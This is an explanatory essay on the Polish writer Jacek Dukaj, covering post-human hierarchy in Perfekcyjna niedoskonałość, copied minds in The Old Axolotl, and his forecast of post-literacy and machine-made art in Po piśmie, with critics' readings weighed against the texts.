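# Jacek Dukaj on machine minds, post-humanity and the end of literate culture

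## Dukaj's background and "Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość" (1990–2004)

Jacek Dukaj, born in 1974 in Tarnów in southern Poland, is a science-fiction novelist and essayist. For more than twenty years he has written about minds that outgrow the human form and what is left for people to do once such minds exist. He published his first story, "Złota Galera" ("The Golden Galley"), in the monthly *Fantastyka* when he was sixteen, and later studied philosophy at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków.

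Polish critics commonly treat Dukaj as the heir of Stanisław Lem, the author of *Solaris*, and the comparison also appears on his website, dukaj.pl. In *Uchronia Dukaja*, Gorliński-Kucik (2015) traces the far-future novels to *Summa technologiae*, the 1964 treatise in which Lem imagined humanity taking charge of its own evolution. In *Poetyka heterotopii w literaturze i sztuce współczesnej*, Czurko (2014) describes a story in which Dukaj reviews an invented scholarly book, dated 2071, about works written by three posthumous simulations of Lem.

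Dukaj won six Janusz A. Zajdel Awards, the leading Polish prize for science fiction, between 2000 and 2010. *Lód* (*Ice*, 2007), an alternative history set in 1924, brought him the Kościelski Award and the European Union Prize for Literature. The OF Blog's *Jacek Dukaj Interview* (2003) reported that his work was coming to English readers, shortly after the animated film of his story "The Cathedral" earned an Oscar nomination. *Ice* was not published in English until November 2025.

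The technological singularity is the predicted moment when artificial intelligence starts to develop faster than human intelligence. Transhumanism is the movement to use science and technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Posthumanism is a wider change of outlook, away from treating the human being as the measure of everything and towards an interest in animals, things and machines as well.

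### An astronaut from 2092

Dukaj wrote most of *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* ("Perfect Imperfection") between 1998 and 2000 and published it in 2004. Its hero, the astronaut Adam Zamoyski, leaves Earth in 2092 to examine an anomaly in space-time and dies on the mission. The sponsor of his resurrection rebuilds his body from a genetic record in the wreck. He wakes in the 29th century but doesn't know it, because an implant in his brain alters what he sees to fit the world he remembers. When a failed attempt on his life damages the implant, he starts to see his real surroundings. Angelika McPherson, the youngest member of a powerful family, becomes his guide. She and others have to explain everything to him, and Gorliński-Kucik remarks that Dukaj uses these explanations to inform the reader too.

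The greatest powers of the age are fighting over Zamoyski, and for most of the book he has no idea why.

### The law of Progress

Humanity in this future is one civilisation among many, and all of them follow what dukaj.pl's *An Ideal Imperfection* calls "the same, inevitable road of Progress". They move from biological bodies to digital minds that still obey the physics of our universe, and then to beings that do not. Each chapter opens with entries from an invented encyclopedia, and Dukaj uses some of them to set out a short deductive argument for this progression.

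The argument begins with the claim that everything that exists changes over time, in a passage that Ligmanowska (2015) quotes in *W stronę nieśmiertelności*. A change can leave a form better adapted to its surroundings, worse adapted, or equally well adapted, and the degree of adaptation determines the form's chance of survival. An intelligent being can choose its changes instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Intelligent life therefore defeats and crowds out life without intelligence, in a line that Potent-Ambroziewicz (2017) singles out in *Od morfy po mech*. The argument ends with the claim that any given environment has exactly one Perfect Form. If that is right, every civilisation that keeps choosing well is moving towards the same form, wherever it started.

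The argument is weak at its last step, because nothing before it rules out an environment with several equally good solutions, and evolution on Earth has produced many forms that coexist. A defender could reply that an intelligence free to redesign itself would not get stuck on a second-best form, as animals do. That reply rules out inferior forms, but not several equally good ones. The plot depends on there being a single best form, because without one the argument describes a tendency and not a law. Dukaj later maintained in his own name that technology offers no alternative path.

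In the story, a scientist called Remy has drawn the law as a curve. The vertical axis is intelligence, and the horizontal axis is adaptation, meaning the ability to use the universe's resources for one's own purposes. Two thresholds divide the curve into three parts. Below the first, beings change only through natural evolution. Beyond it they redesign themselves with technology, and beyond the second they redesign physics. Animals are at the bottom of the curve, followed by the stahs (short for "standard Homo sapiens"), the phoebe ("post-human being") and the inclusion.

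A stahs keeps a human body and usually has spare copies ready. Ronge (2020), in *Kartezjusz — Lyotard — Dukaj*, explains that the mind, which Dukaj calls the *fren*, moves into the next copy when it needs one. The technology would permit several bodies at a time, but the accepted criteria of humanity allow only one. Phoebes have dropped those criteria. They exist as pure information, can appear in any shape and in many places at once, and can rewrite their own characters.

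The step from phoebe to inclusion requires changing the laws of physics. A mind made of information needs hardware, and the constants of physics limit how good that hardware can be. Dukaj calls the best machine our universe permits the Ultimate Computer. Anyone who wants to think better than that machine allows needs different constants. His characters use *kraft*, a technique for shaping space-time, to make pocket universes whose constants suit computation better than ours do. An inclusion is a conscious universe of this kind, a mind that sets its own physics.

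The Ultimate Inclusion is at the top of the curve. In *Przez maszynę do Boga*, Atłas-Leśniewicz (2015) defines it as the combination of physical constants that yields the highest possible intelligence. She describes it as an abstraction that civilisations search for but have not found.

At the climax, Zamoyski learns that he is a tool, not a resurrected astronaut. An alien inclusion, the Zmartwychwstaniec (Resurrected One), cut him out of itself and shaped him to find the first universe, from which all others descend and whose physics is the most general. What everybody took for the whole universe is an inclusion inside a larger world, so its Ultimate Inclusion would be only a local maximum. The alien dismisses it in advance as a "wretched bastard". Ligmanowska identifies the alien as the Ultimate Inclusion itself. Atłas-Leśniewicz does not, and the text supports her reading, since the alien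 describes the Ultimate Inclusion as something that humans are looking for and that could never rival it.

### What an ordinary human can still own, decide and understand

Property and office in the novel evidently do not correspond very closely to intelligence. The first sentence introduces Judas McPherson, Angelika's father, who has landed estates, seats in both Lodges (the organs of government), the presidency of Gnosis Incorporated, and more than two hundred hectares of the Plateau, the medium in which phoebes exist. It ends by saying that someone has murdered him twice that day. Judas is a stahs of the First Tradition, close to the bottom of the curve, yet he is one of the most influential people in the book, which Ligmanowska finds astonishing.

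But Judas has spare bodies and a place in the ruling civilisation. About 99 per cent of the people on Earth have neither. They live in comfort and amusement under the rule of the remaining one per cent, and Atłas-Leśniewicz observes that they could not end that rule if they tried. Gorliński-Kucik adds that they choose not to know how far development has gone. Orthodox stahs refuse to have their minds uploaded and so remain mortal.

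A stahs may stay human or become a phoebe, and the step into artificial bodies is reversible. Even after Zamoyski has learned to live in two bodies at once, he could still go back to one. In their private lives, people in this world keep their agency (*podmiotowość*, Dukaj's word for being the one who decides about one's own life).

They can no longer understand what the beings above them are doing. Dukaj compares a human guessing at an inclusion's motives to an ant forming an idea of the man who steps over it. It is also hard to say how far a person's decisions are their own when a cleverer being shaped that person. Zamoyski is the extreme case, but Angelika also suspects that her father planned her like one of his company's inclusions. She tells Zamoyski that it makes no difference, because she lives, thinks and feels as she does, and the reasons for which she came into existence lie outside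 her. This is a decent answer to the worry about origins, but a person who is fully at peace with their own wishes may still not know what the cleverer beings will do next.

Atłas-Leśniewicz points out that the singularity in the novel brought no war between artificial intelligences, post-humans and biological people. The ranks hardly compete for goods, because nanotechnology has ended scarcity and beings who can make universes do not need what a stahs needs. According to dukaj.pl, the biological human survives as both a relic and "a sanctity". The hierarchy follows from the curve alone. Beings who foresee more can plan around those who foresee less, with or without ill will, and no vote or law makes up the difference. The Resurrected One bears people no grudge, but it makes Zamoyski because it wants its first universe, and in doing so it exposes the whole of human civilisation to destruction.

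### A grammar for phoebes

Polish past-tense verbs show the gender of their subject. A man says *dostałem* for "I received", and a woman says *dostałam*. Dukaj needed a form for phoebes, and the neuter would have demeaned them because Polish uses it for animals and the immature. He replaced the feminine *a* with *u*, giving *dostałum*, and added a pronoun, *onu*, with its own case forms. When Zamoyski asks a phoebe why "it" would not do, the phoebe replies drily that phoebes are not sexless at all, but that asking their sex is like asking whether someone is blond when that person can have hair of any colour, or none.

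A scene that Atłas-Leśniewicz quotes shows how the grammar fits the nature of the beings. The phoebe de la Roche finds a cake sickly sweet, does not want to spoil a good mood, and edits the taste: *Postanowiłu – lubiłu*, "decided – liked". De la Roche then takes a second helping. Potent-Ambroziewicz warns against reading such passages as only about gender. In her view, the forms belong to the larger question of where the limits of the human lie once body and character can both be revised.

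The grammar has been used outside the book. Poles call the forms dukaisms, and zaimki.pl's *An overview of Polish nonbinary pronouns* lists them among the most popular choices of non-binary people, but notes that they can sound alien at first. Translators used them in the Polish versions of the video games *Apex Legends* (2019) and *Bugsnax* (2020) and of the comic *Gender Queer*. In the Polish edition of Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, a non-binary character uses the forms Dukaj made for post-humans, while the narrator, who is part machine and has no gender, speaks in the neuter.

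### Optimism, neutrality and the price of immortality

Critics disagree about whether Dukaj recommends this future, warns against it or does neither. Atłas-Leśniewicz reads the novel as a survey of transhumanist ideas and calls its tone mostly optimistic, since death, form, sex, looks and tastes have all become matters of choice. She also examines its politics more closely than other critics do, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a singleton, a single supreme power that nobody can dislodge. In her reading, the Resurrected One comes close to being a bad singleton, because it is immensely strong and cares only for its own progress. The ruling one per cent seems better, because it grew out of humanity and knows human needs, but the people in its care have given up on progress and regressed.

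That elite also keeps the Wars, weapon programs that it breeds by letting them fight one another in isolation for hundreds of millions of accelerated years. Nobody in the book asks whether the Wars are conscious, but Atłas-Leśniewicz does. She argues that, by the novel's own rules, programs this complex must either be conscious or carry a block that prevents consciousness, and that neither option is as humane as it seems.

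Her evidence supports a bleaker view than the one she reaches. The freedom she admires belongs mainly to the one per cent. Gorliński-Kucik shows how easily readers forget this, since Dukaj sets most of the action of his novels among elites and gives perhaps a tenth of the text to everyone else. Gorliński-Kucik reads the resulting order as conservative: people are unequal by nature, and those at the top deserve more and owe the rest leadership.

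Ronge denies that the novel contains any verdict. He starts from what the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard called the end of grand narratives, the stories in which humanity progresses towards complete knowledge or a just society. Anti-utopias, he argues, still tell those stories but give them a bad ending. Dukaj abandons them by imagining a future that nobody has much reason to long for or dread. Physics and bodies have changed beyond recognition, but relations between its inhabitants are much like those between people today.

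The novel keeps an Enlightenment model of the world but removes its optimism. Descartes argued that the thinking self needs no body. In the novel's 29th century this is an established fact, since the *fren* persists and the body is optional, to a degree that Ronge finds close to parody. Science has confirmed the old hypotheses about nature, but humanity has not improved as expected.

Ronge is right about the intrigues, which would suit a Renaissance court, but neutrality is harder to defend. In the closing paragraphs, body and mind stretch towards the Ultimate Inclusion like a plant towards light, and the narrator asks who would ever renounce perfection. The book then ends with a quotation from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who believed that evolution converges on God. This is clearly a grand narrative. The best defence of Ronge's reading is that the hero's maker designed him to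 seek what he longs for.

Ligmanowska compares the novel's treatment of immortality with that in *Fiasko* (*Fiasco*), Lem's last novel. Both heroes are dead spacemen whom a later age revives for a mission. Lem's doctors need two bodies to restore one man, who never finds out which of the two he was. He travels to the planet Quinta, cannot make sense of its inhabitants, forgets to return to the ship in time and dies as the planet burns. His story begins and ends in death, and Ligmanowska takes Lem to mean that reason will go on without human beings, whom nothing can save. Zamoyski's story is instead one of ascent. Dukaj's people shed their bodies gladly and remain recognisably people, so she judges him the more optimistic and human-centred writer.

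Ligmanowska's best material, however, supports the opposite view. Judas calls the body one more layer of clothing, and Angelika assures Zamoyski that death means nothing, yet she fights for every breath when her own body dies. The novel, in a passage Ligmanowska quotes, defines death as the end of a structure in the form that makes up its identity, through decay or through transformation into another form. By that definition, the improvement that turns a stahs into a phoebe may kill the stahs and leave only a successor. According to Atłas-Leśniewicz, even the Resurrected One could not adapt to other universes without risking its identity, so it made Zamoyski and sent him instead. Dukaj returned to this problem with the mind copies in *The Old Axolotl*.

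On the last pages, Zamoyski is about to become a phoebe. Dukaj had planned a trilogy, and the two remaining volumes might have described what followed. Six years after publication, he said he had first waited for physicists to clear up certain problems and then become absorbed in other ideas. He said he had a plan for the sequels but did not expect to write them in the foreseeable future. Neither has appeared, and he has announced no work on them.

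## The Old Axolotl: copied minds after the death of all life (2015)

People in *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* move their minds between bodies and assume they survive the move. Dukaj dropped that assumption in *Starość aksolotla* (*The Old Axolotl*), a short novel published in Polish and English in March 2015. Fewer than eighteen thousand people hurriedly copy their minds before radiation kills all life on Earth, and the copies continue for centuries in robot bodies. The question is whether these people saved human beings or only a "self-deceiving afterimage" (dukaj.pl, *The Old Axolotl*).

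### The Extermination

The story starts in a near future that differs from the present mainly in having more robots. A neutron ray from space sweeps round the globe from east to west, killing every organism but leaving machines and buildings untouched. It hits Japan first, so people further west have a little time. Grześ (Bartek in the English translation) looks after hardware at a Warsaw company. He and a colleague fetch an InSoul3 from the storeroom, a device that scans a player's mind to make a video game character. It had disappeared from shops after a controversy about copying consciousness, but amateurs kept writing unofficial software for it. Grześ scans himself before the ray kills his body.

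The reviewer Rachel Cordasco writes in GLLI's *Speculative Fiction in Translation* that 17,946 people got through. Many of them went straight to the internet, where a virus destroyed them. Some arrived damaged, and others had died halfway through the scan. Kaliszuk (2016), in *Postapokalipsa i teraźniejszość*, calls the result a perfidious joke, because the human race now consists largely of gamers and IT people, with hardly any engineers or scientists.

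The survivors call themselves transformers, after the toy robots. They take over industrial machines, sexbots and anything else that can move, and Grześ joins those in Tokyo, where the best robots are. Their societies grow out of the guilds of online games, which last only as long as they benefit their members. The first war is over spare parts, servers and electricity, and the second is over whether to bring back biological people. The "heavy metal" faction holds that there is no way back to the body. "Soft metal" wants to restore biological bodies, though its own members could never live in one, and "trash metal" wants machine people and biological people to live side by side. Grześ belongs to soft metal, which wins.

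### What the copies lack

Twenty-three days after the Extermination, a transformer called SoulEater tells Grześ that the InSoul3 read only some currents on the surface of the brain and the shadow of its structure. This was enough for a convincing game character, and the device used tricks for the rest. SoulEater says nobody had ever found a way to digitise a mind, and concludes that all the humans died in the Extermination.

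A copy runs like any other program, so it can slow down, duplicate itself, move to another machine or delete itself. The scanning software affects its temperament. The package Grześ used, made by a group called the Uraloczka Team, left him with recurring depression. He has to slow himself almost to a standstill to avoid deleting himself, and his companions make a copy of him in that state in case he does. Later, an application called Morpheus lets him dream.

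Most obviously, the copies miss having bodies. In a Tokyo bar, robots weighing a quarter of a ton run special software for holding a vodka glass, although the drinks are fake and nobody there can swallow. They show feelings with "emotes", ready-made images such as the comedian Louis de Funès picking his nose in disgust. Potent-Ambroziewicz traces the loss through Dukaj's language. In his text, the transformers turn their cameras away where people would turn their eyes. But when a problem keeps Grześ awake at night, Dukaj keeps the human phrase and adds in brackets that there are no eyelids and it isn't quite sleep, though the feeling is the same. She argues that the transformers first wanted their machines to serve as bodies, for gesture and closeness, and came to treat them as mere tools when this failed.

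The copies don't grow either. One transformer predicts that another ten thousand days will pass without their training a single new technician, since none of them has ever learned anything really new or changed a habit. The reply is that this may be so, but they will do everything faster and better. Because they train no new technicians, Grześ, a repairman, becomes indispensable. The copies can duplicate themselves but cannot have children, and they have found nothing to want except the life they lost. After 27 years most have stopped pretending. When they are not working or watching old films, they stand like statues, *roboty bez roboty* ("robots without work", a pun on the Polish *robota*, "work").

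### People or an after-image

SoulEater argues that a device that read only part of the brain cannot have saved all of a person, which is hard to answer. The best reply in the book comes from a transformer called Frances Rory, some three years after the Extermination. Grześ tells her that everyone, even those who won't admit it, feels that something other than the body was torn out of them. She asks how he would know if the soul did get stuck on the wires, and where his "man from Sèvres" is to measure them against. Sèvres, near Paris, is where the standard metre and kilogram are kept. Her point weakens Grześ's appeal to his feeling of loss, because he has nothing to compare himself with, but it doesn't answer SoulEater, who infers the loss from the device and needs no comparison.

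In a later scene, Grześ wonders what disappears between a feeling and its emote. Jarlinka, a transformer who knows genetics, finds the question absurd. For Jarlinka, transformers rage, rejoice, weep and love in emotes, so the emotes are their feelings. If Jarlinka is right, the copies have a new kind of inner life.

These arguments do not really conflict. SoulEater gives good reasons to think that the Grześ who lived in Warsaw is dead, but the copy that mourns him may still be somebody. Dukaj's characters tend to treat whether the original survived and whether the copy is a person as one question, but a short episode shows the difference. Grześ copies himself onto a neighbouring partition of the disk and talks to himself for hours, after which one of the two deletes itself completely. Both had the same memories and character, so neither could claim on those grounds to be the one true Grześ.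 Yet the deletion looks very much like a suicide, which is also how Potent-Ambroziewicz explains the transformers' word for it, and only a person of some sort can commit suicide.

The evidence for a missing soul is mostly Grześ's own misery, which is unreliable because his scanning software makes him depressed. A reader cannot tell whether he senses a real gap or suffers from a bug. Other transformers grieve too, as in the Tokyo bar where a screen replays the android's death from *Blade Runner*, but Kaliszuk observes that only Grześ never gets over it. The critic Grzegorz Jankowicz, whom Kaliszuk quotes from a 2015 essay whose title means "The Sadness of Robots", says the others stop asking because an answer would not improve their situation. Gorliński-Kucik (2016), in *The Relocation of Literature*, identifies the mood as *nolensum*, the melancholy that afflicts the heroes of Dukaj's earlier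 *Linia oporu* ("Line of Resistance"), and finds rather too much of it in *The Old Axolotl*.

### Built machines and rebuilt people

All the transformers are copied human beings. The novel's closest thing to a built AI is the irigochi, toy robots made to keep children company and adapt to their moods and characters. *Życie po życiu albo republika bytów* (Woźniak 2019) treats them as central to the book. With no children left, the irigochi start linking up on their own into temporary swarms, which Grześ calls vectors. The toys respond to their surroundings in new ways, which the copies have trouble doing, though nothing suggests that a swarm thinks as a person does.

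They matter most in Genesis 2.0, the project to remake biological life from genetic records. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), transformers grow a new generation of humans, the *ludziaki* ("humanos" in English), and bring them up among irigochi. Jarlinka says that the genome is the same as before, but that whether genes switch on or off also depends on a memory outside the DNA, which passes from one generation to the next. This overstates the biology, since the body erases most of that memory between generations. Grześ's worry doesn't depend on this claim. He thinks that because culture isn't in the DNA, the games, lullabies, nannies and punishments of these first few years will shape the whole new humanity.

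He turns out to be right. The children copy their facial expressions from cartoons, and one boy insists on being called Indy, after Indiana Jones. Within about eighty years they are living in something like a Disney and Pixar theme park, and each generation is more childish than the last. Long before that, Grześ leaves MIT for what used to be Kenya, hoping to raise a human being closer to the old kind.

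Grześ's favourite among the children is Alicja, who recognises him in whatever body he turns up. He watches her play in fallen leaves inside a cloud of irigochi and decides that she is part of the swarm, just as the toys are, and neither controls it nor is merely mirrored by it. She has no chip in her brain and has simply grown up this way. He wonders whether he would miss Alicja or the swarm. Woźniak concludes that a being in this world consists of its relations to others, and that Grześ fails to apply the lesson to himself. This reading fits Alicja well but Grześ less so, because his trouble is that no set of relations, old or new, makes him feel whole.

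The novel's machine characters are copied people, so it contains no struggle between humanity and an AI with aims of its own. The transformers work out that the killers were an advanced civilisation from elsewhere, which sent the ray through a wormhole to remove a species that might one day have become a threat. The copies have the limits of interrupted human beings, so they are little guide to what a mind built from scratch might want or learn.

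### The larva that breeds

The axolotl is a Mexican salamander that normally keeps its larval form for life and breeds in that form, although a hormone injection can turn it into a land animal. Grześ, half dreaming, calls it the most useless of creatures, because a stage that was supposed to be temporary reproduces by itself and makes the adult redundant. He goes on to say that people are complete only in the womb and spend the rest of their lives decaying. For the copied minds, he says, copying was the hormone injection, and now they cannot remember what being human was. Rory objects that human foetuses don't breed, and that the copied minds had no choice about whether to transform.

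Critics disagree about what the axolotl represents. For Gorliński-Kucik, it is biological humanity, a larva that reproduces until someone forces it into its next form. In his reading, the ray acts as the hormone that triggers the change, and the transformer is the adult form. He finds a hopeful lesson in the book, that the "content" of humanity will outlast every change of container. Kaliszuk applies the image to the civilisation after the catastrophe and sees it as an immature form that gives birth to further imperfect forms. The humanos later copy their own minds too, becoming copies of copies.

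Kaliszuk's version fits the text better. If the copies are the adult form, by Grześ's own account they are the useless part. The ending is also hard to reconcile with the survival of any content. Grześ withdraws from the others and rusts in a damaged robot while hundreds of millions of days pass. Gorliński-Kucik himself quotes the passage in which probably nobody remembers man any more and "only hardware remains". Although this is the view of a single failing mind, and other transformers had gone on to plan orbital stations to preserve knowledge and genetic material, Dukaj ends with that mind's view.

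Kaliszuk argues more broadly that the catastrophe depicts the present. In his reading, the world before it is almost ours, and the survivors are today's geeks, who have plenty of information but little critical sense. Afterwards they rearrange what is left of the old order and invent nothing. Grześ stands for the reader, who uses digital devices competently without quite understanding them and cannot imagine being human without a body. Much in the novel supports this reading. Kaliszuk also calls the catastrophe an evolutionary improvement of humanity, which is less convincing because he quotes the complaint that no transformer ever learns anything.

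Potent-Ambroziewicz writes more about the human condition than about the present. In her view, Dukaj's characters remain prisoners of their intellect whatever body they have, and never reach the truth about themselves. Woźniak finds *The Old Axolotl* much gloomier about leaving the body than the earlier *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość*, whose hero chooses his own transformation. He quotes Lem's claim in *Summa technologiae* that accepting robots as humanity's successors would be collective suicide disguised as continuation. Beniamin Kłaniecki and E. Dawson Varughese (2025) treat the loss of the body as a question of belonging, and compare the novel with *Clone* (2018), by the Indian writer Priya Sarukkai Chabria. In a 2020 interview, Dukaj traced stories of escape from the body to the old idea of progress as liberation from nature, which explains their appeal without endorsing it.

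### A book without paper

Dukaj conceived *The Old Axolotl* as an e-book, and at first it had no paper edition. Links in the Polish text open the guilds' emblems and notes explaining the novel's world. The book also has drawings of the robots, which readers could 3D-print, and pictures with doctored quotations, such as "So mech created man in his own image". The story is linear despite the links. Stanley Bill's English translation lacks the hypertext, according to a translator's note in Gorliński-Kucik's article.

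Dukaj explained the format in "Bibliomachia", an essay in the magazine *Książki*. He compared reading an e-book among a million distractions to walking a tightrope over an abyss in a thunderstorm. Because he assumed that people now read amid dozens of other streams of information, he wrote the novel in layers, with explanations in notes so that they don't hold up the plot. He concluded that literature would manage perfectly well without the paper book. Gorliński-Kucik sees the same idea in the plot, where minds leave their bodies as the novel leaves paper. He predicted that no printed edition would follow, but one appeared in 2019.

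Netflix's Belgian series *Into the Night* (2020) and its Turkish spin-off *Yakamoz S-245* (2022) keep the deadly radiation but drop the copied minds, and follow living people who flee by plane and submarine. In May 2022, naekranie.pl reported that Dukaj had founded a company, Nolensum, to turn the novel into a game called *Hardware Dreams*, which had no release date. His current studio, Dukaj Games, is instead starting with *The Cathedral*, which dukaj.pl lists for 2028.

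## "Po piśmie": the forecast that writing will lose its place (2010–2019)

Dukaj had already concluded that literature could manage without paper when he argued in *Po piśmie* ("After Writing"), a 2019 book of essays, that people will come to manage without writing itself. He calls this condition post-literacy (*postpiśmienność*), in which writing survives but is no longer the main way to think and pass on experience. Five shorter essays from 2013 to 2017 lead up to the long title essay. Dukaj had tried out parts of the idea in an article and a short novel, both from 2010.

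### Two texts from 2010

The article, "Za długie, nie przeczytam…" ("Too Long, Won't Read…"), came out in the weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny* on 18 August 2010. According to the summary in Kucharczyk's *Wojna ciała z technologią* (2025), Dukaj argues that music, pictures and plays appeal to senses that evolved over millions of years, but nobody evolved to read. Readers need long training to turn marks into meanings, and this training measurably changes the brain. Dukaj cites experiments in which imagining a small *a* and a capital *A* activated different brain regions. He infers that children who grow up online will think and remember differently from their parents.

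He also describes a "literature of Google" that adapts to such readers. Its novels consist of short blocks that read like scenes in a television series, as in Stieg Larsson's *Millennium* books. They run many plots at once because the reader cannot open another browser window on the page, and they repeat themselves so that readers don't get lost. Kucharczyk objects that Dukaj leaves out the unpredictability of literature, which creates meanings beyond the plot. This unpredictability is a good reason to keep reading, but it doesn't show that many people will.

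The short novel *Linia oporu* is about finding a purpose when every need is met. Paweł Kostrzewa is twenty-seven and lives in a future where everyone is guaranteed goods, health and youth. People spend their time in the virtual world, which they call "spirit", and refer to physical reality as "muck". Paweł designs new virtual worlds to give them purposes. He has manufactured a new kind of longing from cinnamon, white hair in the wind, a repeated bass note and a boy's breath. He is on his fourth degree course and will leave it unfinished like the others. He decides that an absolutely free person cannot be told apart from an empty one.

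In an interview that Kucharczyk cites, Dukaj said he had drawn on online games, whose makers had spent years testing how to set people one goal after another. The goals of such a game make no sense to outsiders but matter completely to the players. The novel leaves open whether a goal designed by somebody else can give a life purpose. At the end, Paweł runs out happily among people in the May sunshine, and Kucharczyk notes that this may be another simulation. Kucharczyk also thinks the novel largely describes today's world. He is right about scattered attention, but most people still work because they have to.

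### From speech to direct transfer

According to *Post-literate Poetics* (Gorliński-Kucik, 2019), the theory in *Po piśmie* starts from the assumption that people have an instinct to share what they have lived through. It treats human history as the history of the means of sharing, in which people switch to a new means when it conveys experience better. Speech came first, and writing followed when farming and towns produced a surplus that somebody had to record.

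Speech and writing turn experience into symbols, which the listener or reader has to turn back into something like the experience. Sound and image recording removes most of that work, so Dukaj sees it as the start of the direct transfer of experience, which means passing on what someone lived through without putting it into words or other symbols. The account on dukaj.pl runs from the phonograph through television and the internet to virtual reality, all of which still work through the senses. In the last stage, a machine would produce the experience directly in the cortex, which no existing implant can do.

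Each means of sharing produces a *myślunek*, a style of thinking deeper than a person's opinions. Writing taught people to reason logically, to handle abstractions and to imagine the inner life of strangers. Dukaj remarks that drawing a conclusion from two premises is close to torture for people without writing. He later argued that voters who no longer think in writing cannot judge the risks of AI. In his scheme, oral people think in verbs and literate people in nouns. Post-literate people will think in adjectives, because only the quality of an experience will matter to them.

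Dukaj argues that people will stop writing because it is slow and they no longer need it to succeed. Its last advantage, in his view, is that it trains the brain to concentrate on one thing for a long time. He doesn't call the change a decline. He says people who grew up with books will see it as a catastrophe, but they will be judging it by the values of writing, and IQ tests are based on those values too.

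The *przeżywacze*, or experiencers, come next. Other people's experiences stream through them, and they act on the impulses they receive. They cannot check where an experience came from, so the difference between fact and fiction stops mattering. In one example, six people form a loop in which "John lives Frank who lives Pierre". Gorliński-Kucik recognises himself in this, because in the evenings he "lives" Krzysztof Gonciarz, a Polish video blogger in Tokyo, and feels sad with him over a wrecked drone.

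Dukaj compares the experiencers' state to flow, the absorption in which people lose track of time and of themselves. The comparison is weak, because psychologists mostly find flow in demanding activities such as climbing or chess, whereas the experiencers are passive. He consoles literate people with the thought that they may find work as engineers of other people's experiences, and that literacy may one day return.

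### The tool that uses its user

If the experiencers don't decide what flows through them, something else must. This leads to the book's second theme, that tools become subjects while their users become objects. Dukaj argues that playing a game turns its rules into a subject. Gorliński-Kucik illustrates this with literature. Writers, critics and scholars refer to one another's texts and conventions and believe they are playing a game of literature, but Dukaj would say that literature is playing them. He says that "what uses us here has no intellect, no intention, no will."

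He had dramatised the idea a year earlier in "Imperium chmur" ("The Empire of Clouds", 2018), an alternative history about a metal lighter than air. Kiyoko, an assistant to one of the men who guard its secret, takes down speech in a quick script that resembles painting, then copies it into ordinary Japanese characters. The two versions sound alike but differ in meaning, and neither she nor her employer can say why. This process produces knowledge that works, but nobody can retrace the steps that led to it.

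A thing without a will cannot decide anything, so "subject" is a metaphor here. Dukaj's examples support a more modest claim, that how a tool works sometimes explains people's behaviour better than their own intentions do, just as natural selection explains the wing without a designer. People can therefore lose agency even if the tool doesn't gain any.

### Art that machines can make

In *Sztuka w czasach sztucznej inteligencji* ("Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Dukaj applies this to culture. He first gave the essay as a lecture, and the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza* published it in 2017. He defines AI very broadly, as knowledge about people that exists outside people and helps to supply what they want. This includes spell-checkers and the procedures Hollywood uses to adjust a film to its audience. He uses the name Logos for all reasoning that runs outside human heads, in language,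 writing, procedures and machines.

Dukaj starts from the critic Walter Benjamin, who argued in the 1930s that mechanical copying strips art of its aura, the effect of meeting a unique work in its own time and place. Dukaj thinks the important question now is whether a machine made the work, rather than whether a machine can copy it. In his account, the public responds by fetishizing authenticity. He says YouTube stars do better without polish, and Donald Trump won in 2016 by looking like the opposite of a politician run by machines. For a while, in this account, lived human experience is the only art with an aura.

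Dukaj expects this phase to pass. He imagines a reader absorbed in a novel who then finds out that a neural network trained on billions of texts wrote it. The reader could take back the feelings the novel stirred, but Dukaj thinks people will keep them and begin to see something human in the program. He wrote this before OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and it describes rather well how such programs came to learn.

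Dukaj argues that two things at first tie machine-made art to people. AI learns from human culture, and people's reactions determine whether a work succeeds. Both ties weaken as AI learns increasingly from AI-made works and tests new ones on its own models of an audience that those works have shaped. He compares this to a servant who always brings your favourite dish before you ask. After a while, it is hard to say whether the taste is yours or the servant's. Dukaj underrates one check on this process, which is that a company whose models drifted too far from real customers would presumably lose them. But this check is weak if the customers' tastes drift as well.

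The essay ends with the human artist, who might still make something no program has made but asks what the point would be. Dukaj cites figurative painting as a precedent, since artists largely gave it up after photography, though nobody forbade it. Chess and go are counterexamples, because people still play both long after programs beat the champions.

In *Obrazy przyszłości*, Strachowski complains that Dukaj never defines art here and ignores artists who had already worked with computers. His example is Gerhard Richter's window for Cologne Cathedral, in which a computer arranged 11,500 coloured squares at random. The complaint about the definition is fair. But Richter's computer used no information about the people who would look at the window, so it was not AI in Dukaj's sense.

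### Speculation, borrowing and the defence of writing

*Po piśmie* draws on neurology, linguistics and philosophy but contains no original research. Dukaj admits that he "stole every brick" from other people and only arranged them. The critic Michał Tabaczyński finds the arrangement too simple. He says that Dukaj reduces literature to linear plots, treats the printing press as a sudden revolution, and forgets that class, gender and the body shape people as much as writing does. Gorliński-Kucik replies that the linear novel had by far the widest influence, and that Dukaj does describe a gradual change, in which Netflix series still follow the logic of writing while preparing viewers for something else.

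His main defence is that readers should treat the book as a literary essay by a futurist, like those of Lem. Science-fiction writers, he says, sometimes lose their way and still reach their destination. This protects Dukaj from complaints about footnotes, but if the argument need not hold, only events can show whether the forecast was any good. Gorliński-Kucik's remark that the book is enjoyable even if it is wrong doesn't help readers judge the forecast.

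Gorliński-Kucik also notes similarities between Dukaj and Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Homo Deus*. Both expect algorithms to know people better than people know themselves, and foresee a population without work that consumes art made by machines. He says they differ in method because Harari "never hypothesizes" and Dukaj does so constantly, but that cannot be quite right, since he also reports Harari's predictions of a superhuman elite and the end of democracy in the same article. A better distinction is that Dukaj derives everything from a single cause, the changing means of sharing experience, which makes his account easier to refute than Harari's and therefore more interesting to test.

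Zawojski, in *Wprowadzenie do rozmyślań o kulturze i sztuce w epoce AI*, points out that Dukaj seems to have overlooked Vilém Flusser, a Czech-born philosopher of media. Flusser had asked whether writing has a future more than thirty years earlier, in a book first published in German in 1987. This doesn't make Dukaj wrong, and he never claimed to have discovered new facts. But it matters for the timing of his forecast, because people had already been predicting the end of writing for three decades, during which they took up e-mail, text messages and the web.

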